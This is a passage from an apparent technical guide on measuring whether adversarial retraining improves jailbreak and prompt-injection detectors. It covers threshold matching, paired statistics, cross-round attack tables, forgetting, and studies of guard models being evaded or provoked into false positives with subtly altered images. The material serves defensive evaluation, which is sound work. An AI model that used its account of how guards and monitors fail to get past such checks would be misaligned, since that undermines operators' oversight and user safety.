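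They called the unseen variants "out-of-distribution", which suggests a harder test than this was. Every variant modified a strategy the guard had just trained on, for example with a different encoding, a greater length or a new framing, and none came from a new attack family. The benchmark also fixed the variants beforehand, so no attacker could probe the retrained guard and adjust. The separate requests were probably more alike than they look, given how many near-copies Golchin and Wetter found in AdvBench.

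The test on benign prompts was also easy, because the benign training prompts and the prompts used to measure refusals both came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have fitted the guard to that collection. The experiment is good evidence that a few examples can block a known attack technique and close variants of it, but it provides almost no evidence about how the guard would handle a new one.

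Later work found that gap to be large. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of 100 plain harmful requests and did substantially worse on 300 jailbreak prompts of types absent from its training. Piet and colleagues tested their continuously retrained detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack that it had not encountered. A separate monitor caught four times as many of these attacks, and they conclude that the detector could not generalise to new attacks. Akhi's classifier caught 18.2% of the encoded attacks before it received its 24 examples. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the wider practice of testing defences on fixed collections of attack prompts that worked against earlier models.

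If a held-out family turns up in live traffic, the operator should train on the examples found there, because protecting users matters more than preserving a test. The frozen prompts can stay in use, but from that round on they measure how well the detector handles new versions of a known technique. The evaluator should mark the change on any chart of the results, since training on 24 examples could by itself cause a jump in recall at that point.

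## Comparing a detector before and after one retraining

With a frozen held-out set, an evaluator can give D0 and D1 exactly the same prompts. Retraining changes the scores a detector assigns, so each version needs its own threshold to keep the false-positive rates equal. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the false-positive rate, such as 1% or 0.1%, before seeing any results for D1.
2. Run both versions on all the prompts and save the scores as well as the labels.
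3. Using benign prompts from the tuning portion, find the threshold at which each version flags the chosen share.
4. Apply those thresholds to the held-out attacks. Report recall for each attack family, with the number of prompts and seed prompts in it.
5. Apply the same thresholds to the held-out benign prompts, and report the false-positive rate for each kind.
6. Count the attacks that only D1 caught and the attacks that only D0 caught.

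Steps 3 and 5 use different benign prompts because a threshold suits the prompts used to set it better than new ones. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen published prompt-injection detectors at a 1% false-positive rate. Liu set each threshold on the same benign examples used for the test and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. If the rates in step 5 are clearly unequal, the evaluator can report recall at several false-positive rates, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does at 1%, 5% and 10%.

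Liu's results also show why recall should be broken down by benchmark and attack family. At a 1% false-positive rate, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one public benchmark, BIPIA, and 2.1% of those in another, AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. If the two benchmarks were pooled, its recall would depend mainly on how many prompts came from each. Retraining on one attack family can produce a similar imbalance, and a large gain on that family can hide losses on others in the pooled recall.

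### A lower threshold can look like learning

Suppose D0 has 85% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, and its scores for benign prompts and for attacks follow two bell curves of the same width. Lowering D0's threshold until recall reaches 88% raises the false-positive rate to about 1.4%. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the lower threshold catches 30 more attacks in every million prompts and wrongly flags about 4,300 more benign ones. An operator who lowered the threshold while retraining and reported only recall could attribute the three-point gain to the new training data.

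A significance test will not show whether an improvement came from retraining or from a lower threshold. Lowering a threshold can only add flags, so if it caught 30 more of 1,000 attacks, it would miss none that were caught before, and the improvement would be significant under almost any test. If D1 misses nothing that D0 caught, the evaluator should check the thresholds before crediting the retraining.

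Retraining can unintentionally shift a detector's scores. A detector trained on a larger share of attacks than before will tend to score every prompt higher, including benign ones. Chance in training can also shift the scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained the same detector five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The threshold that gave the best F1 score on their validation prompts ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although all five versions did about equally well on the test. A threshold chosen for one version may therefore be far from the best one for the next.

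The benign prompts in step 3 should be the kind that the detector will screen in use. At its default threshold, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages in Liu's tests, but 30.1% of the harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, which simulates AI agents at work, and 66.9% of those in a second agent benchmark. Length matters as well, because some detectors split a long document into windows and flag the document if any window scores above the threshold. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a false-positive rate of 1% per window becomes 98% for the document. An evaluator has to set such a detector's threshold on whole documents of realistic length.

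Comparing false-positive rates also requires enough benign prompts. *PVDetector* (2026) sets its thresholds for a false-positive rate of at most 1% using 100 benign queries, so a threshold can flag at most one of them. If it flags exactly one, the true rate could plausibly be about 0.4% to 4.7%. Even with 10,000 benign prompts, a threshold that measures exactly at a 0.1% target could have a true rate of roughly 0.06% to 0.17%. Two versions of a detector can easily differ by that much and still have the same measured false-positive rate.

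### Accuracy on a half-benign test

Many test sets are about half attacks and half benign prompts, but attacks are usually rare in live traffic. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and a detector has 95% recall. The table shows the detector's results over a million prompts at two false-positive rates, and the accuracy it would have on a half-benign test set.

| | 1% false-positive rate | 0.1% false-positive rate |
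|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged, out of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Benign prompts flagged, out of 999,000 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 9% | about 49% |
| Accuracy on a half-benign test | 97.00% | 97.45% |

Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.45 percentage points to accuracy on the half-benign test, so accuracy can rank two versions in the wrong order. Suppose D0 had 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, while D1 had 94% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. D0's accuracy would be 97.00% and D1's would be 96.95%. Most operators would still prefer D1, because in a million prompts it would miss ten more attacks but wrongly flag about 9,000 fewer benign prompts.

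Shire and Kim's results show the same effect in a trained detector. On a test set that was 47% benign, their best detector had an F1 score of 0.988. They calculated its precision, the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, for traffic with fewer attacks. Precision was 89% when one prompt in 10 was an attack, 43% when it was one in 100, and 7% when it was one in 1,000.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after an input is flagged. *PromptShield* (2025) tested a popular detector at its default threshold, where it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless use. The paper questions whether any provider would deploy it. At one attack per 1,000 prompts, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct. A flag rate of several percent may still be acceptable in the first stage of a chain, because the second stage checks every flag. For agents, the share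 of tasks interrupted can be higher than the false-positive rate, because one task involves many tool outputs. In Liu's tests, ProtectAI v2's 30.1% false-positive rate on tool outputs would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks.

### Newly caught and newly missed attacks

Suppose both versions now have the same false-positive rate, and recall on 1,000 held-out attacks has risen from 85.0% to 88.0%. Because both versions saw the same attacks, the evaluator can compare them prompt by prompt:

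| | D1 caught | D1 missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 caught | 820 | 30 | 850 |
| D0 missed | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The 820 attacks that both caught and the 90 that both missed cannot show which version is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 90, of which D1 newly caught 60 and newly missed 30. If retraining had made no difference to recall, each of the 90 would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

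(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

If there were no real difference, a value this large would turn up about twice in 1,000 comparisons (p ≈ 0.002).

An unpaired test, which treats the two recall figures as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 attacks, gives a borderline p ≈ 0.05. The estimated gain is three points either way, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points with pairing and from almost zero to 6 points without it. Pairing narrows the interval because some attacks are hard for both versions, and comparing the versions on the same attacks removes that shared difficulty from the error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends pairing wherever two models answer the same questions.

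Pairing can greatly reduce the number of test samples needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models on public benchmarks. In the median comparison, a standard unpaired formula required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. Two versions of one detector probably agree more often than two unrelated language models do, so the reduction may be even larger here.

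Small attack families need an exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls the two kinds of change "fixes" and "breaks" and gives an example of 20 cases with eight fixes and one break, where the exact p-value is about 0.04. With six fixes and one break it would be 0.125, so the test can detect only large changes in a family with 20 test prompts.

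Testing every family separately also makes a false positive more likely. With ten families and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is about 40% if the tests are independent. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this across all the comparisons, not only those the user chooses to report. An evaluator who expects a gain in one family can name it before the test and use the other families to check whether retraining made the detector worse.

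Someone should also read the newly missed attacks. If the 30 are scattered across families, they may be borderline cases that scored just under the new threshold. If 25 of them belong to one family, retraining has probably made the detector worse at catching that family, and the overall three-point gain is a poor reason to deploy it.

### When 1,000 prompts are worth 149

The calculation above assumes 1,000 independent attacks. If the set instead contains 50 seed prompts with 20 variants each, it carries less information than 1,000 unrelated prompts would, as in the earlier example with 80 seeds.

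The usual correction divides the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of variants per seed and r is the correlation between results within a seed. With 20 variants per seed and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The effective sample size for 1,000 prompts is then 1,000 / 6.7, or about 149.

Comparing two versions requires the correlation between the changes, which Kotawala calculates from the difference between the two models' results on each question. Here that difference is +1 for a newly caught attack, −1 for a newly missed one and 0 otherwise. If the changes also have a within-seed correlation of 0.3, the McNemar statistic falls from 10 to about 1.5, and p rises from 0.002 to about 0.22. With a correlation of 0.05, p would be about 0.02. An evaluator has to estimate the correlation from the results rather than assume either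 value.

Retraining may well make the changes cluster, because new training data often helps with particular kinds of prompt. Kotawala found an extreme case of clustering when comparing two language models on an exam-style benchmark of 12,032 questions. The models were 6.6 points apart, and treating the questions as independent gave an estimate of 432 questions to detect such a gap reliably. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and accounting for this raised the estimate to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains.

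Resampling by seed accounts for this clustering without a separate estimate of the correlation:

1. Draw 50 seeds at random from the 50, allowing repeats, so that some seeds appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each seed drawn, take all 20 variants with both versions' results.
3. Calculate the change in recall.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

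Resampling the 1,000 prompts individually would wrongly treat the variants as independent again. Miller gives a formula that also allows for clustering and considers resampling unnecessary for simple averages. On one reading-comprehension test, correcting for clustering tripled the standard error. Resampling is still convenient for detectors because the evaluator can redraw the benign prompts at the same time and reset both thresholds in every repetition. The interval then includes the uncertainty in the thresholds.

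Writing more variants cannot make up for having too few seeds. With 50 seeds and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 167, no matter how many variants the team writes. To have an 80% chance of detecting the three-point gain in this example, the team would need about 260 seeds with 20 variants each (about 5,200 prompts) or about 340 seeds with five each (about 1,700 prompts). A team that can collect more seeds should usually do that before writing more variants.

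### What the adversarial samples added

Higher recall at the same false-positive rate can show that D1 is better than D0 on these prompts. But the adversarial samples may not have caused the improvement, since D1 also had more data and more training. To test whether they did, an evaluator has to train additional versions as controls.

The most useful control is a version of D0 retrained on the same number of ordinary samples, from the same kinds of source as D0's original training data. The amount of training and the share of benign prompts should match D1's. Suppose recall is 85% for D0, 87% for this control and 88% for D1. Retraining on ordinary samples would then have produced two points of the three-point gain, and the adversarial samples account for the other point.

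Another control requires no training. The evaluator moves D0's threshold until D0's false-positive rate matches D1's rate at its deployed threshold. In the bell-curve example, D0 would have 88% recall at a 1.4% false-positive rate, so a D1 with the same two figures would have gained nothing from retraining.

The evaluator should also repeat the training of D1 and of the ordinary-sample control with different random seeds. (A random seed is the number that sets the order of the training data and other random choices, and is unrelated to a seed prompt.) Five runs of each give a rough idea of how much recall varies by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired and clustered calculations to several models tested on the same questions, which suits comparing D0, D1 and the controls.

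Shire and Kim used most of this design to test a different kind of retraining. They added 419 harmless prompts about security topics to the training data, hoping to reduce false positives on such prompts. They trained two types of detector, each five times with the new prompts and five times without. For DeBERTa, the more accurate type, the results were:

| False-positive rate on harmless security-related prompts | Without the 419 prompts | With them |
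|---|---|---|
| Prompts the researchers wrote for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| Prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| Both together | 38.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining halved the combined rate, but nearly all the improvement was on prompts that resembled the added ones. To test whether the change in thresholds explained the drop, the researchers ran the original versions at the retrained versions' thresholds, and the combined rate stayed near its original level. They did not train a version on 419 ordinary prompts, but I doubt that would have changed the conclusion, because 419 prompts are only 1.5% of their training data.

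The results for their other type of detector, DistilBERT, show why repeated training matters. Its average false-positive rate on the public prompts fell by 7.1 points, with a confidence interval of 5.8 to 8.4 points from resampling the test prompts. That interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, which was large enough that a test across the five pairs gave p = 0.13. Shire and Kim call the reduction suggestive rather than established.

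The right calculation depends on the decision. To choose between two finished detectors, an operator can resample the test prompts to assess which is better. An operator deciding whether to adopt a retraining method will use it to train new versions, so the calculation has to include the variation between training runs. Most claims that "adversarial retraining works" are about the method, but many are based on a single run.

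### AdaptiveGuard: new attacks learned, old performance checked

*AdaptiveGuard*, published in September 2025 by researchers at two Australian universities and the toll-road company Transurban, compares a detector before and after retraining and also tests what it retained from its earlier training. The researchers first trained the detector, a small language model with 137 million parameters, on about 19,000 safe and unsafe prompts in plain language. They added a check for unusual prompts so that an unfamiliar attack would trigger an update.

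To test the updates, the researchers applied ten types of jailbreak to 1,050 harmful requests, 105 for each type. They kept the 992 attacks that the check recognised as unusual. For each type, they set aside 50 attacks for testing and used the rest, about 50, to update the detector one prompt at a time, starting again from the original detector. After each update, they measured recall on the 50 test attacks and the F1 score on 954 plain-language prompts, 640 unsafe and 314 safe. They repeated the procedure with two versions of LlamaGuard, a larger published guard model.

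The detector reached its best recall after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), while LlamaGuard needed a median of four. On the plain-language prompts, the updated detector's median F1 score was 85%, and it moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. The larger LlamaGuard version scored 80%. Changing a small set of parameters added to the detector gave a median recall of 100% on the new attacks and kept F1 at 85%. Changing all the detector's parameters gave the same median recall but lowered F1 to 80%. Measuring only recall on new attacks would therefore have shown almost no difference between the two methods.

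The retention test is the study's best feature, but F1 is a weak measure for it. If F1 treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect, which is the usual convention, a detector that flagged all 954 prompts would score 80.3%. The retrained detector scored almost exactly that when all its parameters were changed, so it may have been flagging nearly everything. A score of 85% is only partly reassuring, because it is compatible with 80% recall and a 16% false-positive rate, or with 95% recall and a 57% false-positive rate. The updates used only attack prompts, so the detector could well have drifted towards flagging everything, and the study did not compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

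The recall figures have limits too. The test leaves out the 58 attacks that the check failed to recognise, which would never have triggered an update. With 50 test attacks per type, a perfect score is compatible with a true recall of about 94%. The test attacks used the same techniques as the attacks in the updates, so they measured only how well the detector handled new requests that used known techniques.

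The researchers also updated one detector on all ten attack types in sequence without restarting. After each update, it caught every test attack of the type it had just been updated on. They take this as evidence that it retained what it had learned about earlier types, but they don't report results for those earlier types, so forgetting over several rounds remains untested.

### Attacks that aim at false positives

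Some attackers want a detector to flag harmless requests. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, presented in August 2026, Shi, Yin and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so slightly that people would be unlikely to notice, to make guard models block legitimate requests that included them. An attacker could spread such pictures online to make a competitor's service unreliable, or to annoy its users until the operator switched the safeguard off.

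The researchers tested four guard models that screen images together with text. With full access to each model, they altered photographs by changing each pixel's brightness by at most 8 or 16 steps on a 255-step scale. With the original photographs, the models flagged between 0% and 0.4% of realistic user requests, such as asking for an edit or a caption. These rates are low partly by design, because the researchers had replaced requests that triggered a flag on the original photographs. With the altered photographs, the models flagged between 70% and 86%. Compressing the altered photographs reduced one model's rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61%.

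None of this would affect recall. A detector could catch 95% of jailbreaks throughout the campaign while blocking most of the people who had picked up an altered photograph. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary traffic from before the campaign would not change either. If one benign request in 1,000 during the campaign contained an altered photograph and the detector flagged 80% of those, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would rise to about 0.18%.

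Retraining could make a detector more or less likely to flag harmless inputs that someone has altered to trigger it, so the comparison between D0 and D1 should include such inputs. The evaluator should report those results separately, because the share of such inputs in real traffic is unknown. HASTE's gain on benign prompts may not carry over to benign prompts that an attacker has altered.

As with other adaptive attacks, the evaluator needs to test D1 on inputs built against it, as well as those built against D0. Pictures altered to trigger one of the four guard models triggered the others less than 4% of the time, which Shi and colleagues attribute to differences in how the models process images. D1 will usually share most of its internals with D0, so more of the old pictures may still work on it. The study covers image-and-text models to which the attacker has full access, so its success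 rates do not transfer directly to detectors that read only text or whose parameters are secret.

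## Testing every version of the detector against every round of attacks

After several rounds, an operator has several versions of the detector and several sets of attacks, each written against a different version. A cross-round table lists each version's recall on each round's attacks. It lets an evaluator tell how much of a change in accuracy comes from the detector and how much from the attackers.

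### Building the table

Before each retraining, the evaluator splits all the attacks submitted in that round, including those the detector caught, into a training portion and a test portion. The split is by seed prompt or attack family, as for the held-out set. Attackers often reuse seeds, so a seed assigned to the test portion in round 1 has to stay there in later rounds. Otherwise D2 could train on new variants of the prompts in the A1 test portion.

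The operator has to keep every version, including D0. Running a few small classifiers on stored prompts takes little effort compared with collecting the attacks. As in any such comparison, the versions' false-positive rates have to match.

Suppose four rounds produce these recalls, in percent (the numbers are invented):

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | **60** | 52 | 45 | 40 |
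| D1 | 90 | **62** | 55 | 50 |
| D2 | 88 | 91 | **63** | 57 |
| D3 | 86 | 90 | 92 | **64** |

Bold figures show each version's accuracy, before retraining, on the attacks written against it. Figures to the left of the bold one are for rounds whose training portions that version was trained on, and figures to the right are for later rounds.

The A4 column shows a large improvement from retraining. Recall on A4, which none of these versions trained on, rises from 40% for D0 to 64% for D3. The bold figures rise only slightly (60, 62, 63 and 64) because the attacks became harder for D0 at nearly the same rate as the detector improved. D0 never changed, but its recall fell from 60% on A1 to 40% on A4. If an operator published only the bold figures, a reader might conclude that three retrainings had achieved almost nothing.

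### Splitting a step into detector change and attack change

Both the detector and the attacks changed between the first two points on the curve, D0 on A1 (60%) and D1 on A2 (62%). To separate their effects, the evaluator changes one at a time, which requires a figure that isn't on the curve.

D0's recall on A2, for example, is 52%. Replacing A1 with A2 while keeping D0 lowers recall from 60% to 52%, an attack change of −8 percentage points. Replacing D0 with D1 on A2 then raises recall to 62%, a detector change of +10 percentage points.

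The other intermediate combination is D1 on A1, at 90%. Replacing the detector first gives a detector change of +30 points, and then replacing the attacks gives an attack change of −28 points. In either order, the two changes add up to the observed +2 points.

They disagree because retraining helped far more on A1 than on A2:

(90 − 60) − (62 − 52) = 20 points.

D1 trained on other attacks from A1, so its 90% reflects familiarity with that round's techniques and authors, much of which did not carry over to A2. The +30 measures how well D1 learned round 1. Operators usually want to know how much that learning helped against the next attacks, which the +10 measures. The evaluator should therefore measure the detector change on attacks from a round that neither version trained on.

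| Step | Change on the curve | Detector change measured on the new attacks | Detector change measured on the old attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 on A1 to D1 on A2 | +2 | +10 detector, −8 attacks | +30 detector, −28 attacks |
| D1 on A2 to D2 on A3 | +1 | +8 detector, −7 attacks | +29 detector, −28 attacks |
| D2 on A3 to D3 on A4 | +1 | +7 detector, −6 attacks | +29 detector, −28 attacks |

Averaging the two answers for the first step gives +20 and −18. That is too generous to the detector, because it includes half of the extra 20 points that the detector gained only on attacks like its training data.

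The same method works for the whole run. Recall rose by 4 points from D0 on A1 to D3 on A4. Changes in the detector added 24 points, and changes in the attacks removed 20. Adding up the three separate steps gives +25 and −21. The two splits differ slightly because each step measures the detector's gain on a different round.

Even the preferred split is biased against D1, because the attackers designed A2 by looking for prompts that D1 misses, and D0 may happen to catch some of these. The +10 therefore probably understates D1's advantage on attacks aimed at neither version, which the evaluator can measure on the held-out set. D0's recall fell after round 1, even though the attackers had stopped aiming at it. It would probably have risen if they had only changed targets, so the later attacks are probably harder in general.

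### Two early examples from abusive-language detection

Researchers built tables like this before jailbreaks existed. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a detector would pass as safe. They collected 1,000 messages in each of three rounds, retrained the detector on all rounds so far, and kept 100 messages per round for testing, alongside 900 safe ones. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class, with the versions renamed to match the notation here.

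| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| D1 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| D2 | 79.0 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| D3 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design, because a message counted only if it got past both D0 and the version then in service. D0's row therefore can't be used to measure how the attacks changed. The same rule makes D1 look better than D2 on round 3, because that test contains only messages D2 had missed.

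The paper's appendix reports how the detectors labelled every message that workers submitted, which makes it possible to undo this filtering. D0 flagged 25.7% of submissions in round 1, 24.3% in round 2 and 16.9% in round 3. The version in service each round flagged 25.7%, 68.4% and 81.0%. Between rounds 1 and 3, changes to the detector raised this figure by 64.1 points and changes in the attacks lowered it by 8.8, for a net rise of 55.3. The workers then switched to replies that were offensive only in the context of a conversation, and D3 flagged 21.8% of those. D0 flagged 5.5% of the same replies, so the drop came from the new kind of attack.

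Dinan and colleagues also trained versions of the detector on ordinary offensive messages. The version trained with 1,000 ordinary messages scored 12.3 on round 3, while D1, trained with 1,000 adversarial messages, scored 32.1. Neither was trained on round 3 messages. The comparison probably understates the value of the adversarial messages, because workers had selected the round 3 messages to get past D2, which is closely related to D1.

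Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, trained a hate-speech detector over four rounds of about 10,000 entries each, keeping a tenth of each round for testing. Later versions of the detector were more accurate, although the test portions also became harder. On HateCheck, a separate fixed test, accuracy rose from 60% to 95%. The study also shows why a round should be divided partly by writer. Accuracy in round 2 was high when the same people had written the training and test entries, but it dropped substantially when the researchers kept some writers out of the training data. After that, about half of each test portion came from writers with no entries in the training data.

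The instructions to the writers also changed. In round 2 they received a list of known weaknesses in such detectors, and in round 3 they had to base entries on real hateful content found online. Any change in the attacks measured between those rounds would include the effect of the new instructions, so a table comparing rounds should record who attacked, what guidance they had and how many attempts they made.

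### Forgetting

Forgetting is when training on new attacks makes a detector worse at catching old ones. To check for it, the evaluator reads down a round's column, starting with the first version trained on that round. In the invented table, recall on A1 falls from 90% to 88% to 86%, and recall on A2 falls from 91% to 90%.

A four-point drop may be due to chance. With 100 test prompts, D3 might miss six attacks that the earlier version caught and catch two that it missed, and the exact paired test gives p ≈ 0.29. With 1,000 prompts and the same proportions, p would be far below 0.001. Even real forgetting may be acceptable, since D3's 86% on A1 is well above D0's 60%. The drop matters more if scores on A1 keep falling in later rounds or if one attack family accounts for most of it.

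A retrained detector's F1 can fall on the original data because false positives rise, even if the detector has forgotten nothing. On the Wikipedia comments that Dinan and colleagues used for the original training, F1 fell from 83.4 for D0 to 78.0 for D3. Recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, so D3 hadn't forgotten how to recognize offensive comments. But precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, which means D3 wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many harmless comments as D0.

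*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested for forgetting in a detector that uses a language model to apply a list of written rules. In each of four rounds, an attack program made up to 30 attempts per harmful request, and a language model wrote new rules from the prompts that got through. Later versions blocked more of the attacks from every earlier round, and the researchers conclude that the detector did not forget. This result is less surprising than it would be for a retrained classifier, because each update adds rules to the existing ones.

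The test is also easy because it uses the same prompts that each version's rules came from, with none held out for testing. Those prompts had all got past the previous version, so that version scores zero on them by construction. Some of the apparent gain could be random, since a language model may block a prompt that it let through the first time. Rerunning the old version on the attacks it missed would show how often this happens. The metric covers only attacks from the same round or earlier, so it cannot measure how attacks change.

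The results against each round's new attacks are a better sign of progress in that study. The share of harmful requests for which no attack got past the detector rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of attempts per successful attack rose from 1.5 to 11.1. The attack program started afresh each round with the same models and the same budget, so most of this rise probably came from improvements in the detector. Scores on public benchmarks barely changed. The initial version already blocked 96% of a sample from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and the final version blocked 99%.

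### Attackers that beat some versions and not others

In the invented table, A4 gives the lowest recall for every version, so the newest attacks are the hardest for all of them to detect. Real attacks may not follow this pattern, because attackers who learn to beat the current detector can lose methods that worked on an older one. The evaluator can check whether the lowest recall in each row always falls in the same column.

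Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, found that the newest attacker was not always the strongest. Their guardrail is a language model that follows written guidance to approve or reject an AI agent's actions. They revised the attacker and the guardrail in turn, four times each, and then ran every attacker against every guardrail. The third attacker was the strongest against the original guardrail and its first two revisions. The second attacker was the strongest against the third revision, and the fourth attacker was the strongest against the fourth revision. Testing with only the newest attacker would have understated the risk for four of the five guardrails.

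But these differences are small. The table covers 65 training tasks, so each task accounts for about 1.5 percentage points. Three of the attacker's updates helped it succeed on about one, three and one more tasks, respectively, against the guardrail then in use. The ranking of the attackers could easily change with a different set of tasks.

Averaged over attackers, attack success fell from 51.0% for the original guardrail to 36.5% after one revision and 32.7% after two. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. Man and colleagues chose the second revision for deployment because it did best in this table. They call the table in-sample because it uses the tasks on which the guardrail was developed, and say it does not estimate performance on new tasks. Choosing the best of five versions from the same table also slightly overstates the chosen version's performance.

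On their separate benchmark, FORK-World, with the same agent and guardrail models as in training, attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time against the original guardrail and 31.1% against the chosen one. That reduction of 8.2 points compares with 18.3 on the training tasks. The two tests use different attackers and tasks, so the gap doesn't measure overfitting alone, but it does show that an in-sample table is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

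Old attackers may also be worth keeping for training. When Man and colleagues trained a guardrail against only the latest attacker each time, instead of a mixture of old and new, the attack success rate on FORK-World was 36.2%.

### DARWIN: rerunning every attacker against every guard

Tables of stored prompts show whether old attacks still work. *DARWIN* describes a more demanding test, in which saved attackers make new attempts against every saved version of the guard. Its attack program chooses from a pool of strategies that grew from 50 to 200 while the guard trained for 20 rounds. The researchers saved the attacker and the guard at seven pool sizes, giving 49 pairings. In each pairing, the attacker had up to 60 queries for each request from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests that the researchers had kept out of the training loop.

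Rerunning the attackers removes the bias described above, because each attacker can adapt to the guard it faces. This measures the attack success rate within 60 queries, which is not directly comparable with recall on stored prompts. The success rate is closer to what an operator needs to know about a determined attacker, but measuring it takes far more resources.

The attacker saved when the pool held 150 strategies succeeded against the earliest saved guard on 84% of requests. Earlier attackers had low success rates against later guards, which the researchers take as evidence against forgetting. As the pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies, the attack success rate against YuFeng-XGuard, a published guard model outside the loop, rose from 82.2% to 99.0%.

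The matrix cannot show whether the guard learned anything beyond the attack program's own repertoire, because its attackers use the same strategies that produced the training data. To test this, *DARWIN* kept some attack families out of both the attack program and the guard's training. It combined 30 strategies from these families with 100 requests that were also new to the system, and generated the test prompts once, without feedback from any guard. The attack success rate on this fixed set, which is the guard's miss rate, fell from 54% for the earliest saved guard to 26% for the final one. Because the attacks stayed the same, the whole improvement comes from changes in the guard.

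This is the study's strongest evidence that the guard learned something general. The researchers attribute the fall to the evolving loop rather than the extra training data, but later guards had also trained on more examples, so the fall alone doesn't show which caused it. Their baseline is a guard trained on attacks from a fixed pool of 50 strategies, and only improvement beyond what that guard achieves can be attributed to the loop.

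However, the excluded-family test contains only attacks, so a guard that had become more likely to flag any disguised prompt would also do better on it. The researchers tried to prevent this by training on nine disguised benign prompts for every disguised attack. The final guard passes nearly all benign prompts on standard benchmarks, but most of these are undisguised exam-style questions. Applying the same 30 strategies to benign requests would show how much of the 28-point gain came from recognising harmful intent. Because the prompts were made with only 30 strategies, the miss rates are also less precise than they would be with the same number of independent prompts.

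### One run of the loop is one observation

The rounds in a cross-round table depend on one another. D1 determines which attacks succeed in round 2, those attacks shape D2, and D2 determines what the attackers try in round 3. If the attackers happen to discover a productive family of attacks early, D1 learns to catch it and they look elsewhere, which changes every later figure. Twenty rounds are therefore one long history, not 20 independent tests of the method, and reporting a p-value for a trend line fitted through them wrongly treats them as independent.

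A paired test on A4 or the held-out set can still show, from a single run, that D3 is better than D0. To judge the retraining method, the team has to start again from D0 and repeat everything, including collecting the attacks.

Suppose three complete runs improve recall on the same held-out set by 24, 9 and 15 points. The average is 16 points, but with only three runs the 95% confidence interval goes from about −3 to 35. Five runs with the same average and spread would narrow it to about 7 to 25. Adding prompts to the test set would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs.

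Each run produces its own attacks, so recall on A4 is not comparable across runs. The held-out set provides a common test. Repeated runs also make it possible to test the detectors from one run on the attacks from another. Those attacks were not aimed at these detectors or used to train them, so this test avoids both problems that complicate the split within a single run.

Retraining several times on the same attacks captures only part of the variation in results. Dinan and colleagues averaged five training runs in their experiment on conversations, but all five used the same messages from the same workers. *DARWIN* lists a single random seed for its guard. Man and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each variant of their system only once, so the five-point advantage of training against a mixture of attackers could be partly luck.

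Repeating a loop that relies on human attackers is expensive, so an operator may have to publish a single run and say that it is a single run. Operators of automated loops have less excuse for running them only once. Huang and colleagues estimate that their four guardrail rounds cost about $11 in total for model usage, so ten complete repetitions would have cost about $110.

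## Checking that the attacks have not become weaker or narrower

A detector's accuracy on new attacks can rise because the detector has improved or because the attacks have become easier. In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services trained attackers and defenders against each other. They warn that a defender's training reward keeps rising after its attacker stops improving, so the reward alone cannot show whether training is still making progress or the attacker has stalled. The same is true of a detector's accuracy across retraining rounds.

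Attackers can fail in several ways without anyone noticing. They may make fewer attempts than before, or a program that writes the attacks may settle on one trick and repeat it. The attacks may also target an old version of the detector, as in the HASTE experiment, where the detector under attack never changed. Each problem needs its own check:

| Possible problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Attackers make fewer attempts | Fix the budget and report success at several numbers of attempts |
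| Attackers have become less capable | Have them attack a reference detector that never changes |
| The attack program repeats itself | Measure how much the attacks differ from one another |
| The attacks target an old version | Collect new adaptive attacks against the latest version |

### Fixing the attempt budget

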